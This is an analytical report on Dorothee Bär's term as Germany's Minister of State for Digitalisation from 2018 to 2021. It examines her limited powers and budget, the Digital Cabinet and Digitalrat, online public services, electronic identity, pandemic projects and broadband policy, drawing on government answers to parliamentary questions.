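# Dorothee Bär as Germany's Minister of State for Digitalisation, 2018–2021

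## The post, its powers and its resources

Dorothee Bär is a German politician of the Christian Social Union (CSU), the Bavarian sister party of Angela Merkel's Christian Democratic Union (CDU). She entered the Bundestag, the federal parliament, in 2002, and from 2013 to 2018 she was parliamentary state secretary, a minister's political deputy, in the Ministry of Transport and Digital Infrastructure. In March 2018 she moved to the Chancellery, the Chancellor's office, as Minister of State and Federal Government Commissioner for Digitalisation. The post was new and lasted until Merkel's fourth and last government left office in December 2021.

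In German politics, digitalisation covers broadband, online public services, computers in schools, data law, support for technology firms and more. The CDU, the CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD), who formed the coalition of 2018, chose to create a post in the Chancellery rather than gather these areas into one ministry. The decision seems to have come late. On 5 March 2018, days before the government took office, the internet industry association eco (2018) welcomed a "last-minute" decision. BITMi, which represents mid-sized IT companies, pointed out that appointing a digital minister had been an election promise, and criticised the coalition for not adding a ministry.

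The complaint behind the promise dated back to at least 2013, when a Bundestag commission of inquiry said that weak structures in the executive were slowing progress. In the preamble to a later Kleine Anfrage, a set of written questions from a Bundestag group that the government must answer in writing, the Greens presented Bär's post as an attempt to fix this. The federal government replied in June 2021 (Bundesregierung, 2021), six months before the post ceased to exist.

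### Ministerial responsibility and the rank of a Minister of State

Article 65 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, lets the Chancellor set general policy guidelines. Within them, each federal minister runs his or her own field independently, a principle called ministerial responsibility (Ressortprinzip). In daily business, one ministry has formal lead responsibility (Federführung) for a given project. It writes the first draft, consults the ministries whose fields the project affects, and later runs the project with its own staff and money. If two ministers cannot agree, the cabinet decides as a body.

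In law, a Minister of State (Staatsministerin) is a parliamentary state secretary with a more prestigious title. She assists the Chancellor and heads no ministry. Only the Chancellor and the federal ministers make up the government in the constitutional sense, so she has no vote in cabinet. Because each minister is responsible for their own ministry, Bär could not make ministers change their digital projects.

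In June 2021 the government said that Bär prepared meetings of the Digital Cabinet, the cabinet committee on digitalisation, in a group of state secretaries, and that she urged ministries on or mediated between them as they carried out their projects. She could not order a ministry to do anything. The Chancellery as a whole was hardly more assertive with the ministries. When the Greens asked whether the government had pushed for an innovation unit in every ministry, it answered in a single sentence that each ministry decides this for itself.

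A request for figures showed how little Bär could achieve by urging ministries to act. In autumn 2019 the Bundestag's Committee on the Digital Agenda asked for a written report on federal spending on digital policy. According to the Greens' preamble to the Bundesregierung's *Digitalpolitischer Bundeshaushalt 2020*, an answer of February 2020, Bär asked the ministries for the information but received almost nothing, and some objected that nobody had defined "digital" spending. Cotar, Schulz and colleagues (2020), of the right-wing AfD group, similarly complained in *Jährlicher Bericht der Bundesregierung über digitalpolitisch relevante Haushaltsposten* that Bär and officials from six ministries had all failed to supply an overview at the committee session of 13 November 2019.

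Both accounts come from the opposition. The government's explanation was fair but incomplete. German budget law sorts spending by type and function and has no category for "digital", and most of the relevant budget lines are only partly digital. But in May 2018 all the ministries had contributed to a list of digital spending after Anja Hajduk, a Green member of parliament, asked for one during the budget negotiations. In February 2020 the government promised to survey the ministries once a year. The Greens reported that in October 2020 Bär again came to the committee without an overview, and that only three of fourteen ministries had sent in written reports, which they had marked for official use only. The survey for 2021 then appeared in the Bundesregierung's *Digitalpolitischer Bundeshaushalt 2021* (2021), again in answer to a parliamentary question. So the ministries produced figures when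 the government owed them to the Bundestag, except for the defence ministry, which maintained that it could not separate digital from other spending. They seem to have found it easier to ignore a request from Bär alone.

### Braun, Bär and Department 6

Bär also shared digital policy with two other people in the Chancellery. Helge Braun (CDU) headed the Chancellery and had cabinet rank as minister for special tasks. Eva Christiansen, a long-standing adviser to Merkel, headed Department 6, which the Chancellery set up in 2018 for political planning, innovation and digital policy.

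Outsiders had trouble telling the three jobs apart. BITMi called the split between Bär and Braun unclear before she had started. In November 2018 the Green members Rößner, Christmann and colleagues asked the government in *Digitalgremien der Bundesregierung* (2018) who did what, where the three remits overlapped, and whether Bär would get a project budget. The confusion lasted. The Greens wrote in one preamble that Braun chaired the Digital Cabinet on the Chancellor's behalf, and in another, about a year later, that Bär chaired it. According to the government, Merkel led the meetings herself.

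The June 2021 answer is the best guide to the split between Bär and Braun, because the Greens asked nearly the same question about each of them, namely which digital projects they had led and which they had taken part in. On Bär, the federal government replied that each ministry leads in its own field, and then listed sixteen examples of her "engagement". It named no project that Braun had led either. It said that he had given the subject new importance in the Chancellery and that the Chancellery coordinated the ministries and tried to speed up their main projects, and it mentioned the new department in that connection. It then listed nine achievements.

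The two lists overlap a good deal. Both include the government's data strategy, a pandemic hackathon, a training scheme for managers and the work on digital identities. Braun's list also has the founding of a federal software company, a law on public registers and the end of paper correspondence between federal authorities. Bär's is worded differently, mostly in terms of commitment, accompaniment and dialogue. She campaigned among the federal states, accompanied pilot projects, represented the government at G7 meetings on digital policy, and talked to teachers, parents, businesses and the press. There are two exceptions. According to the first item, she steered as well as mediated when the ministries agreed on joint strategies, and one initiative, for clearer advertising rules for influencers, ended in a change to the law. Still, her list includes no project that she had the formal duty to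 carry out.

Braun was in overall charge, Christiansen headed the department, and Bär had the public role and the job of persuasion. None of them had lead responsibility for the large digital projects, but Braun sat in cabinet and could speak to other ministers as a fellow minister.

### Staff and money

In early November 2018, replying to a question from the liberal Free Democrats (FDP) about costs, the Bundesregierung (2018) reported that the Chancellery had received 31 new posts for digitalisation that year, five of them for Bär's office. Eight months into the term, the Chancellery had filled 17 of these posts, 13 with existing federal staff and four with new recruits. Neither the 2018 budget act nor the draft for 2019 added any more.

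The same answer lists new digital bodies across the government and the budget lines that paid for them. Department 6 had four lines in 2018, totalling €1.04 million (€205,000, €285,000, €200,000 and €350,000). For 2019 the Chancellery had requested €2.39 million (€205,000, €1.085 million, €700,000 and €400,000). It had taken over three of the four 2018 lines, worth €835,000, from the interior ministry in March. These lines pay for outside experts and services, and salaries are extra.

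This money belonged to the department. The table had no separate line for Bär or for the Digitalrat, the government's council of outside experts, which drew on one of the department's lines.

| Body or budget line | 2018 | 2019 (draft or requested) |
|---|---|---|
| Department 6 in the Chancellery, all listed lines | €1.04m | €2.39m |
| Labour ministry's think tank on digital work | no line of its own | €3.0m |
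| New agency for cybersecurity research (interior and defence ministries) | €15m | €50m |
| Interior ministry, title 532 38, under "modern administration" | €47.8m | €92.8m |

Title 532 38, one of several budget lines managed by the interior ministry's digital department, was about 46 times as large as everything listed for Department 6 in 2018, and about 39 times as large in the plans for 2019. Even the labour ministry's think tank, a single unit, was due to have more money than the whole Chancellery department. A coordinating office needs less money than a ministry that builds online services, so some difference was to be expected. But the figures do show that the interior ministry could pay for projects itself, while Department 6 had to ask others for funding.

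The Chancellery later received more money, but it went to a company, DigitalService4Germany. The federal government created this in-house software developer in 2020 by taking over a small non-governmental organisation, and provided €9.525 million in start-up funding for 2020 to 2022. Ministries paid for the software projects they commissioned from it. The government's breakdown of the 2021 tranche of AI funding also has no entry for Bär. That tranche came to €500.5 million, including €150 million for the research ministry, €132 million for the economics ministry and €78 million for the labour ministry.

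It does include €2 million for the Commissioner for Culture and Media. Like Bär, the commissioner was a Minister of State at the Chancellery, but she had her own chapter in the federal budget, and in 2018 she put €1.5 million from it into a staff unit for communication, planning and digitalisation. The title of Minister of State therefore did not rule out a budget, and the coalition could have given Bär one but did not. In 2021 the government confirmed that it had no plans for new cross-ministry budget lines for digital policy.

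### The criticism and the government's reply

Industry associations welcomed Bär's appointment but worried about the powers and resources of her post. On the day of eco's statement Bitkom (2018), the largest association of the digital economy, praised her expertise and asked for "rights and resources" to go with her title. Above all, it wanted her to have a "digital reservation" (Digitalvorbehalt) over every law that touches digital questions, modelled on the finance ministry's right over laws that cost money. Under the government's rules of procedure, a finance minister who loses a cabinet vote on a matter of financial importance can object and force a second vote, and the measure then passes only if the Chancellor votes with the majority. Ministries therefore tend to settle with the finance ministry beforehand. With a comparable right, Bär could have held up a bill that still required paper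 forms, for example. BITMi argued more bluntly that her role would be effective only with something like a veto.

The FDP wanted to go further and create a digital ministry. In its June 2018 motion, *Programm zur Beschleunigung der Digitalisierung in Deutschland* (Höferlin, Schulz and colleagues, 2018), the party counted 482 employees working on digitalisation in 244 teams and 76 departments across 14 ministries. It argued that nobody could assign responsibility in such a system. The AfD also called for a digital ministry. The Greens focused on Bär's post, and by 2021 they were describing it in a question to the government as having very limited powers and no budget right of its own. The government did not dispute either point in its answer.

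The government's standing defence was that digital policy cuts across all ministries. The Bundesregierung (2019) told the FDP that almost every unit of the federal administration worked on some aspect of it, so a complete list of units or posts was impossible. The FDP made the same observation but took it as a reason to bring the work together. The government preferred to leave the work where the expertise was, since the health ministry, for example, already knew about hospitals and a digital ministry would have to learn about them.

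That argument is more convincing as a case against a ministry that does everything than as a defence of Bär's post. Public finance also cuts across all ministries, and the finance ministry has strong rights over the others for that reason. A coordinator of fourteen ministries arguably needs a veto more than a minister with her own field does. The government never fully answered this point.

The federal government defended the existing arrangement in an answer to the Bundestag on the digital budget, sent with a letter from Bär's office as Commissioner for Digitalisation dated 14 February 2020. It cited her appointment as proof of the new weight it gave to digital policy. The Chancellery's task, it said, was mainly to coordinate, so that the responsible ministries would carry out their projects together and in a common direction. It added that money was not the only measure of good digital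 policy, since a better legal framework may need no extra funds. Asked whether it was planning or considering a new ministry, new steering powers or new cross-ministry budget lines, it replied that it had no further plans at present. Because the letter was written on behalf of the whole government, it is weak evidence of what Bär herself wanted, but it does show the position her office put its name to two years into the job.

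In June 2021 the Greens asked the federal government whether it considered the post's powers and resources sufficient. It replied that the next government would have to decide whether new challenges called for changes, and it gave the same answer about a digital ministry. An election was three months away, which may partly explain why it did not give a firmer answer.

The volume of complaint is limited evidence against Bär's post, because associations and opposition parties lament the failure of digital projects under every German government, as the sociologist Stefan Kühl observed in *Anspruchssenkung, Verinselung und Gremienvervielfältigung*. The government's own answers are better evidence. They show that Bär had five staff posts and no lead responsibility, and that the government had no plans to change her powers or funding.

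### What replaced the post

Olaf Scholz (SPD) succeeded Merkel on 8 December 2021 and reorganised digital policy by decree the same day. Nobody replaced Bär. Scholz renamed the transport ministry the Ministry for Digital and Transport and moved the Chancellery's operational digital projects there. He moved the strategic steering of federal IT from the Chancellery to the interior ministry. In March 2022, the Bundesregierung (2022) told the CDU/CSU group that the interior ministry and the Chancellery were still negotiating the details of that transfer.

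The CDU and CSU, by then in opposition, asked why the new government had not put all digital powers into one ministry. The government replied that digitalisation cuts across all ministries. Merkel's Chancellery had given the FDP the same answer three years earlier.

However, a government paper on the new division of work (Bundesregierung, 2022) gave the renamed ministry lead responsibility for a new digital strategy covering all ministries. The projects themselves remained spread across ministries. In November 2024, Bitkom (2024) still found start-ups and the digital economy in the economics ministry, a central IT project in the finance ministry, and by far the most digital projects in the interior ministry.

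Germany got a single digital ministry in 2025, when a decree of 6 May created the Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation under Karsten Wildberger, a former business executive. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) noted that it was the first German ministry to combine digitalisation and state modernisation, and Bitkom (2025) welcomed a ministry with its own budget. As a federal minister, Wildberger has a vote in cabinet, and ministerial responsibility protects his field from outside interference, just as it kept Bär from intervening in other ministers' fields.

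*Neuordnung der Digitalpolitik* (2025), the Bundesregierung's answer to the Greens that July, also discusses the digital ministry's right to approve major federal IT spending. This right is probably the sharpest contrast with the earlier post. A ministry that wants to buy a large IT system must show the digital ministry its plans and figures to get its consent. When Bär asked for figures in 2019, she had no such consent to withhold if she did not receive them.

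A right over spending is narrower than the right over laws that the industry had wanted for Bär. Bitkom's *Digitalaufsicht und Verwaltungsmodernisierung* (2025), written in April, shortly before the ministry began work, still listed a digital reservation among the conditions for success, along with coordination rights and an adequate budget. Bitkom had been asking for the reservation since the week Bär's appointment became public. Bär returned to government in May 2025 as Minister for Research, Technology and Space.

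## The Digital Cabinet and the Digitalrat

In 2018 the government also created two bodies to coordinate its digital policy, neither of which could make binding decisions. Ministers discussed their digital projects in the Digital Cabinet, and outside experts advised the government through the Digitalrat.

### How a matter moved through the Digital Cabinet

The federal government reported in June 2021 that all federal ministers attended the Digital Cabinet, along with the federal IT commissioner and the Ministers of State for digitalisation and for culture and media. Merkel chaired it, and Bär prepared the meetings with a group of state secretaries, the ministers' deputies. Regular items included the Digitalrat's proposals and progress on the Online Access Act, the 2017 law on digital public services.

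When the Greens asked in early 2021 what the committee had decided, the federal government replied that cabinet committees only prepare the cabinet's decisions and make recommendations, and do not make decisions themselves. But a few months later it listed two "decisions" on its data strategy among the committee's results. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the same ministers sat in both bodies and could adopt in cabinet what they had agreed in committee.

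The data strategy, a plan for getting the state, firms and researchers to use and share more data, went first to the state secretaries' round, for example. Kühl, who interviewed 45 people in and around the federal administration for his article on digital projects, describes a strong convention that officials negotiate only with counterparts of their own rank. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes up from heads of unit to heads of department, then to state secretaries and finally to ministers. Bär's rank let her negotiate with the state secretaries as an equal, but one who held out could pass the dispute up to a minister, who outranked her.

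The Digital Cabinet then agreed on the main points of the strategy and later on the final text, which the full cabinet adopted in January 2021. After that, the ministries were again responsible for the measures. The Digital Cabinet heard the first report on the measures' progress in June 2021. The Bundesregierung credited Bär with steering and mediating but named no passage or measure of the strategy that she had changed.

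By June 2021 the Digital Cabinet had met six times. The cabinet had also held two retreats on digital policy, in Potsdam in November 2018 and in Meseberg a year later. In February 2021 the Greens complained that the committee had met only four times since 2018, and the government did not dispute the number. Both counts can be right, because the committee met again by June. Six meetings amount to about one every six or seven months, which is too rare for settling everyday disputes between ministries.

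Some of the most important results came from the retreats, where the cabinet could make formal decisions. It adopted the AI strategy in Potsdam and a mobile phone coverage strategy in Meseberg. The government also listed ending paper correspondence between federal authorities among the Digital Cabinet's matters. That required a cabinet decision, and extending it to correspondence with the states required a further decision by the conference of state premiers.

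### The Implementation Strategy and its progress figures

The Digital Cabinet also supervised the Implementation Strategy, which the cabinet had adopted in Potsdam on 15 November 2018. The Bundesregierung's *Digitalisierung gestalten* (2018) groups the government's digital projects into five fields: digital skills, infrastructure, innovation, society and the modern state. The ministries picked the projects themselves. Each project has a lead ministry, a set of goals and a list of steps to reach them.

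These steps vary widely. For the DigitalPakt Schule, a programme to equip some 43,000 schools, the research ministry needed a change to the constitution, an agreement with the states and funding rules from each state by mid-2019. It planned to spend up to €5 billion over five years. For its project on digital skills in the health professions, the health ministry planned to rank the possible measures and then carry out those within federal responsibility. For a family ministry initiative on children and media, the only step listed is an office that opened in 2015, three years before the strategy, and has worked continuously since.

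The Greens counted 111 measures and found no priorities or unifying vision. They also asked why several promises from the coalition agreement were missing, including a legal right to fast internet from 2025 and end-to-end encryption for everyone. The federal government (Bundesregierung) replied in *„Umsetzungsstrategie zur Gestaltung des digitalen Wandels“ ohne diverse digitalpolitische Vorhaben* (March 2019) that ministries were also working on projects outside the list, and that it preferred a "living" document to a closed collection. It added that each field opens with common guiding statements.

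This reply is fair on the missing projects, because the preface had already stated that ministries would do more than the strategy listed, but it is weaker on priorities. When each ministry enters its own main projects, the list shows what fourteen ministries consider important, but nobody has had to rank projects across ministries.

The preface also promised to measure and publish how far the government reached its goals, but in June 2021 the government reported progress on steps. Over 90 percent of them were "running or even finished", according to the Bundesregierung, and just over 8 percent were still in planning or completely open.

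The first figure combines steps that were finished with steps still under way, so it doesn't show how many were finished. It would be the same whether ministries had finished 85 percent of the steps and were working on another 6, or had finished 5 percent and were working on 86. A step like the family ministry's office counts as under way from the first day and can stay that way permanently. The total number of steps also changed, since the government added new measures as it updated the strategy. The 90 percent therefore shows very little beyond the fact that few steps had been left untouched.

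In the same answer, the government gave separate figures for the data strategy's running measures (over 70 percent) and finished ones (about 5 percent). A combined figure of 75 percent would have hidden the fact that ministries had completed roughly one in fifteen of the measures they had started. That share is understandable for a strategy five months old. The Implementation Strategy was two and a half years old by then, and its share of finished steps was probably much higher, so it is odd that the government did not give it.

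Kühl suspects that progress monitors also influence which projects ministries choose. A funding programme is easy to complete on paper because one unit can run it and pay out the money without asking other ministries, whereas a shared technical standard needs everyone's consent. He argues that ministries that expect to be compared will put forward the easier projects. He offers this as a thesis and mainly has in mind monitors run by industry associations, but the conditions he describes were present in the Implementation Strategy, where ministries both chose the projects and carried them out.

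### The Digitalrat

Merkel announced the Digitalrat in her government declaration of 21 March 2018, and a decree of 7 August established it. Its ten members first met on 22 August and served until the end of the parliamentary term. Katrin Suder, until recently a state secretary, chaired it. According to the Hannover Messe trade fair, the members included Chris Boos, who founded the AI company Arago, Stephanie Kaiser, who founded the health start-up Heartbeat Labs, and Andreas Weigend, a physicist by training who taught at Stanford. All members served unpaid, though in September 2018 the government had not yet settled their expense allowances.

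Merkel had called the council powerful and said she wanted uncomfortable questions from it. The AfD asked what budget and powers justified calling it powerful. The Bundesregierung (2018) answered that the council had no powers and no budget of its own, and did not need them because its value lay in its members' experience. The council could choose its own subjects or take commissions from the government. The AfD also pointed out that Merkel and Suder had publicly named rather different priorities, with Merkel listing broadband and schools and Suder listing changes in work and society. The government did not say which priorities took precedence.

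In January 2019, the government told the FDP that the Chancellery had set aside €90,000 for the Digitalrat's work that year (Bundesregierung 2019), so "no budget of its own" is not quite accurate. The other expert councils attached to the Chancellery had much more. The Normenkontrollrat, which checks the government's estimates of what new rules will cost to comply with, had €440,000, and the Council for Sustainable Development had almost €8 million.

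Unlike the Digitalrat, the Normenkontrollrat rests on a law, and its opinion goes to parliament with the bill, so a ministry that ignores it does so publicly. The Digitalrat met in confidence and could publish its opinions only in agreement with the Chancellery. The government said that it would judge the Digitalrat's success by the effect of its opinions on policy, and that it had no general criteria for deciding which advice to follow. Outsiders could hardly check this effect without knowing what the experts had recommended.

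The choice of members also drew criticism. The AfD asked why they all came from research and business, and none from groups such as the Chaos Computer Club, Germany's best-known hacker association. The federal government answered that it had chosen individuals for their personal qualities, not as representatives of associations, and so had not excluded civil society. It added that the members' international networks would bring in civil society voices.

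This does not really answer the objection. The government could also have appointed someone with a background in digital rights as an individual, just as it appointed founders without asking them to represent their industry. And people whose views reach the council through someone else's network depend on that person's willingness to pass them on. The government had a better answer about Suder. Asked why a recent insider should lead a council of outsiders, it said that proposals have to be workable and that this takes some experience of government.

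Another of the AfD's questions cites the Frankfurter Rundschau of 27 August 2018 on Bär's hopes for the council. According to the AfD, she said the Digitalrat's backing would make it easier for the Chancellor to overcome "resistance in a government". Only the phrase about resistance is in quotation marks, and the rest is the AfD's paraphrase. The idea would fit Bär's position, since she could not give orders and so had good reason to want respected allies. Asked what resistance she meant, the government named none. It said that outside experts could criticise existing projects as well as support them, and that both could help.

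### From advice to an academy

The government's favourite example of the Digitalrat's influence concerned the skills of its own staff. In June 2021 the government said that it expected about 40 percent of federal administration staff to retire, while the work already demanded more digital skills. The Digital Cabinet discussed the Digitalrat's proposals and convened a working group of all ministries on staff in the digital administration (PersDiV). The group's work prompted the creation of the Digitalakademie des Bundes, a federal digital academy to train civil servants.

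The Digitalrat had no powers and the Digital Cabinet could not make decisions, yet the council's advice went through the cabinet and led to a new institution. This was probably partly because better training took no responsibility away from any minister.

It is harder to tell how much of it was the Digitalrat's doing. The Implementation Strategy already included a project on developing and recruiting staff for the digital administration, according to the project list in a Bundesregierung answer of April 2019. The cabinet had adopted that strategy less than three months after the council first met. The experts may have influenced the project at that early stage, or they may have added urgency to something the ministries had planned anyway.

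Bär's share is just as uncertain. The government listed PersDiV and the academy among Braun's achievements, not Bär's, though it did list her support for related schemes such as Work4Germany, which brought outsiders into ministries for a limited time. She may have dealt with the working group in the state secretaries' round, but the government did not credit her with it in either list. Neither list includes the number of civil servants trained.

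### Too many bodies?

Bär also had her own advisory circle, the Innovation Council. It had met by November 2018, when Rößner and colleagues asked who its members were, what was on its agenda and whether it would publish its results. The government's 2021 list of sixteen examples of Bär's engagement did not include the council.

The Greens' question was part of a wider complaint. They listed the Digital Cabinet, the Digitalrat, the Innovation Council, a data ethics commission, a commission on competition law and the labour ministry's think tank, and asked who made sure that these did not duplicate or contradict each other. Parliament had added two commissions of inquiry, and the ministries were also creating new units. The agriculture ministry alone set up a digital sub-department with three new units and put a digital officer in every department, according to *Organisationseinheiten zu Digitalisierung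 und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Geschäftsbereich einzelner Ressorts der Bundesregierung*, a list by parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages.

The government's defence in September 2018 was that the bodies had quite different functions. The Digitalrat would supply ideas and push for modernisation, while the data ethics commission would draw up ethical guidelines and propose specific rules. This defence holds for these two bodies, but the AfD had also asked how the government would avoid duplicated work and what would happen if two bodies gave conflicting advice. The government again cited their different functions and described no procedure for handling conflicting advice. The AfD also asked whether the government would dissolve any older advisory body now that it had a new one, and the government said it would not.

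Kühl argues that such bodies multiply because digital systems need exact common standards, while officials treat ministerial responsibility as untouchable, even for each ministry's internal procedures. Paper files worked despite differences between ministries. The ministries therefore set up committees to agree on standards, but send delegates who see it as their job to protect their own ministry. One interviewee compared them to doormen. When a committee cannot agree, the government creates another at a higher level, where the same conflict often returns. The Digital Cabinet is the last body in this sequence. Kühl concludes that each new body adds coordination work and makes it harder to prevail against the ministries, but lets everyone avoid changing the basic structure.

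His argument is about committees in which ministries negotiate with each other, so it has little bearing on expert councils such as the Digitalrat. He also writes about federal ministries in general, not Bär's term. His argument does fit the Digital Cabinet's weak point rather well, since the committee left every ministry as independent as before. Even the academy fits the pattern, because a problem shared by all ministries led to a working group and then to another institution.

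The cabinet did impose a common way of working on every ministry when it decided to end paper correspondence, so this looks like the best counterexample. But Kühl's 2025 article suggests that the decision had limited effect. He reports that ministries with electronic files often still had to print them out before another ministry could work with them.

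## Digital administration and infrastructure

The decision to end paper correspondence applied to communication between authorities. Citizens and businesses had more to gain from the Online Access Act (OZG), which was meant to spare them many trips to public offices. The interior ministry led this project, and Bär tried to persuade the states to support it.

### Online public services

The year before Bär took office, the EU's 2017 report on digital progress ranked Germany 20th of 28 member states for digital public services. The FDP cited this ranking in a question that the federal government answered in November 2018.

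The Online Access Act (OZG) came into force in August 2017 and gave federal, state and local authorities until the end of 2022 to offer their services online. Parliament had changed Article 91c of the Basic Law that year so that the federal government could legislate on this for all three levels. But local and district offices still handled services such as car registration and building permits, and they kept their own procedures and software. The interior ministry could coordinate the work and help to pay for it, but it could not put a town's building permits online by itself.

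The federal government and the states coordinate their IT in a joint council, the IT-Planungsrat. In 2018 they were planning a small agency in Frankfurt, FITKO, to support the council from 2020. For the OZG, they sorted public services into topic fields. A state that took on a field would develop online services for it, and the other states could adopt them instead of building their own. This saves a lot of work, but only if some states volunteer and the rest are willing to use their software.

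In June 2021 the federal government reported that Bär had urged the states to take on topic fields and organise the work more efficiently. She also promoted digital projects through the "D16", a group of the state ministers, senators and state secretaries responsible for digitalisation. One member was Judith Gerlach of Bavaria, Bär's home state. Fraunhofer's *Interview with Judith Gerlach* introduces her as Germany's first dedicated minister for digital affairs. The federal government had decided against creating a dedicated digital ministry of its own.

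The government did not name any state that had taken on a field, or any service that had gone online sooner, because of Bär. She may still have had an effect, since lobbying of this kind rarely leaves evidence, but nobody can credit her with a particular part of the result.

When Bär left office in December 2021, the authorities had a year left to put their services online, and they missed the deadline for most of them. Simple counts of services "online" can mislead, because a form that works in one town may not be available in the next. In the 2022 edition of the EU's index, which relied largely on data from Bär's last year in office, Germany still scored below the EU average for digital public services.

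In March 2019 Fraunhofer's centre for public IT published an index of digitalisation in Germany, which showed only modest growth in the use of online public services. The FDP's *FDP fordert Digitalisierungsoffensive* (2019) quotes a leading party member, Frank Sitta, as saying that digital contact with authorities had even declined. The press release also gives Fraunhofer's milder finding, so Sitta may have picked out one measure. Neither finding was a sign that Germany would comfortably meet the 2022 deadline.

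### Electronic identity

Many online services need a reliable way to check who is applying. Without one, applicants have to print, sign and post a form they filled in online. Since 2010, German identity cards have had a chip that lets holders prove their identity online with a PIN, but few people used it.

Merkel started an initiative with private companies to build what the government called an "ecosystem" of digital identities. People could use a core identity issued by the state to prove who they were to businesses and public authorities. The project involved the Chancellery and the ministries of the interior, economics, finance, transport and health.

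Bär attended regular workshops and pilot project launches, and presented the electronic identity scheme to specialist audiences. At the conference of state premiers, she pressed the states to accept electronic identity for their own services, since an identity that only federal authorities recognise is of little use for most everyday applications. She also lobbied other EU countries for a scheme that would work across borders.

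In April 2021 the interior ministry commissioned a project called UseID from DigitalService4Germany, the federal software company. According to the June answer, the team would spend until September finding out what kept people from using the existing online identity function of their cards, and would test possible solutions. It would then compare the most promising ones with the plans for the wider identity project by the end of the year. The research was sensible but came late, since the pilots were already under way.

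The initiative's best-known product was ID Wallet, an app for storing a digital driving licence, released in late September 2021, a few days before the federal election. Demand overloaded its servers, security researchers pointed out weaknesses, and its makers withdrew it from the app stores within about a week. Bär's term therefore ended without a widely used replacement for the card. She had promoted the initiative in public and shares some responsibility for the expectations it raised, but she has no part in the app's technical design in the available account of her work.

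### Projects of the pandemic

The pandemic made the gaps in Germany's digital services much more visible and gave Bär more opportunities to bring people together. In March 2020, volunteers met online for #WirVsVirus ("us versus the virus"), a weekend hackathon in which teams developed ideas for dealing with the crisis. Several federal ministries supported it. The Greens later complained that the government had failed to put many of the good ideas from its hackathons into practice.

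A second programme, UpdateDeutschland, followed in March 2021. More than ten states and many municipalities took part, so the teams could meet the authorities that might use their work. Both new and existing projects could join. More than 300 initiatives then received advice and contacts through a follow-up programme run by the non-profit ProjectTogether.

The federal government provided no money specifically for these initiatives, citing budget law. Foundations funded grants of €2,000 a month for three months to 53 people, €318,000 in all. The city of Hamburg promised €500,000, which projects from outside the programme could also apply for.

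Some projects got further than a prototype. IRIS connect linked local health offices to contact-tracing apps, and North Rhine-Westphalia and Thuringia started using it in June 2021. A chatbot that gave victims of discrimination a first legal assessment had 1,000 users and an offer of €200,000 from the economics ministry. The government chose these examples itself, so they are little evidence of how the other initiatives fared.

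Bär promoted both programmes and took part in the exchange with volunteers, while the volunteers and ProjectTogether did much of the practical work. Her contribution was probably useful, because civic projects benefit from having someone in the Chancellery who takes them seriously. But many of the teams next needed a public authority with the money to adopt their software, and she could not offer them one.

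SAP and Deutsche Telekom developed the Corona-Warn-App. The Robert Koch Institute, the public health agency under the health ministry, published it in June 2020. Phones with the app exchanged random codes over Bluetooth, and the app warned people if they had spent time near someone who later reported a positive test.

According to the federal government, Bär "accompanied" the design and later development of the Corona-Warn-App, Germany's contact-tracing app, and mediated between EU countries in favour of compatible apps. Without compatibility, the app could not warn German commuters if they had been exposed to an infected user of another country's app. From October 2020, the German app could exchange warnings with some foreign apps through a common European server. Bär had argued for this, and other governments and the European Commission had also worked for it.

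### The "Bundeszentrale für digitale Aufklärung"

The "Bundeszentrale für digitale Aufklärung", roughly a federal centre for digital education, came closest to being Bär's own project. She launched it in Würzburg on 30 July 2020. According to the FDP's preamble to the federal government's *Bildung, Teilhabe und die Bundeszentrale für Digitale Aufklärung*, one of its aims was to address people's fears and reservations about new technologies. It would also teach parents, teachers and the wider public about data protection, false news and online bullying.

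The name suggested an institution like the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung, the long-established federal agency for civic education. But Bär's centre had no office, and the government did not plan one. The Bundesregierung's *Stand der Umsetzung der „Bundeszentrale für Digitale Aufklärung“* (2021), an answer to the FDP from March of that year, lists what it had done in its first eight months:

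| Project | Audience | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Launch debate on false news, with the University of Würzburg | about 1,000 viewers | €7,215 |
| Expert discussion on digital education | not public | €11,051 |
| Audio series with experts, from March 2021 | 499 listeners by 26 March | €4,313, with €3,160 more planned |
| Online event on teacher training, with the University of Bayreuth | took place on the day of the answer | €9,000 planned |
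| Feasibility study for an information portal | none yet | €20,000 planned |

The centre had spent less than €23,000 by then. The civic education agency had spent more than ten times as much in 2018 on a single project, *Wahre Welle TV*. The agency had also kept a database on media literacy since 2014 and run events for parents on computer games since 2008. With a budget of €97.5 million for 2021, it was much better placed than the centre to do this work. The FDP asked about the agency's projects in detail, presumably to find out why Bär needed a second centre.

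The answer also shows that Bär had some money, despite the common claim that she had none. In 2021 she could draw on a Chancellery budget line for digital policy measures, which covered projects on digital skills, and a second line paid for events. The government did not state the total available to her. She spent so little on the centre that a lack of money may not have been its only problem.

By June 2021 the core of the initiative had become a search tool that would help people find information from different ministries and authorities in one place. Programmers were still working on a test version. After a trial, the government would consider extending the tool to all federal authorities, with the Federal Press Office in charge, so even Bär's own project would have needed another body to take it over. Some of her talks and other material remained online, but the centre did not become an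 institution during her term.

### Broadband, mobile coverage and 5G

The public expected more from a digital minister on infrastructure than on anything else, but it was the area where Bär had the least direct responsibility. A week before Bär took office, the Deutsche Welle journalist Kay-Alexander Scholz explained in *Germany aims for faster internet with new digital minister* (2018) that broadband would remain the transport ministry's job. The previous government had promised fast internet nationwide by 2018, but only about half of rural households had a reasonably fast connection. Scholz partly blamed Deutsche Telekom, the former state monopoly, for upgrading old copper lines instead of moving straight to fibre.

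Responsibility for the networks was divided between two ministries. In the federal government's podcast *Aus Regierungskreisen* (2022), recorded after the change of government, an official recalled that the transport ministry had looked after "digging and building". The economics ministry had set the rules and regulated the networks. Bär had no formal role in either task.

The largest sum of money also did not go through Bär's office. The 2018 budget allocated €2.4 billion to a new special fund for digital infrastructure, which was separate from the ordinary annual budget and created by a law the finance ministry drafted. The fund would pay for gigabit networks, which were the transport ministry's responsibility, and for the DigitalPakt Schule, which was the research ministry's. The allocation was more than two thousand times the size of Department 6's budget lines that year.

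A special fund suits projects that take years because money left unspent in one year stays available for the next, but it does not speed up construction. The finance ministry predicted that the fund would cause little extra administration, which the FDP doubted because so many ministries had a say. The government replied that it would check the individual programmes for value for money, but not the fund itself, and that creating the fund did not oblige it to publish progress reports.

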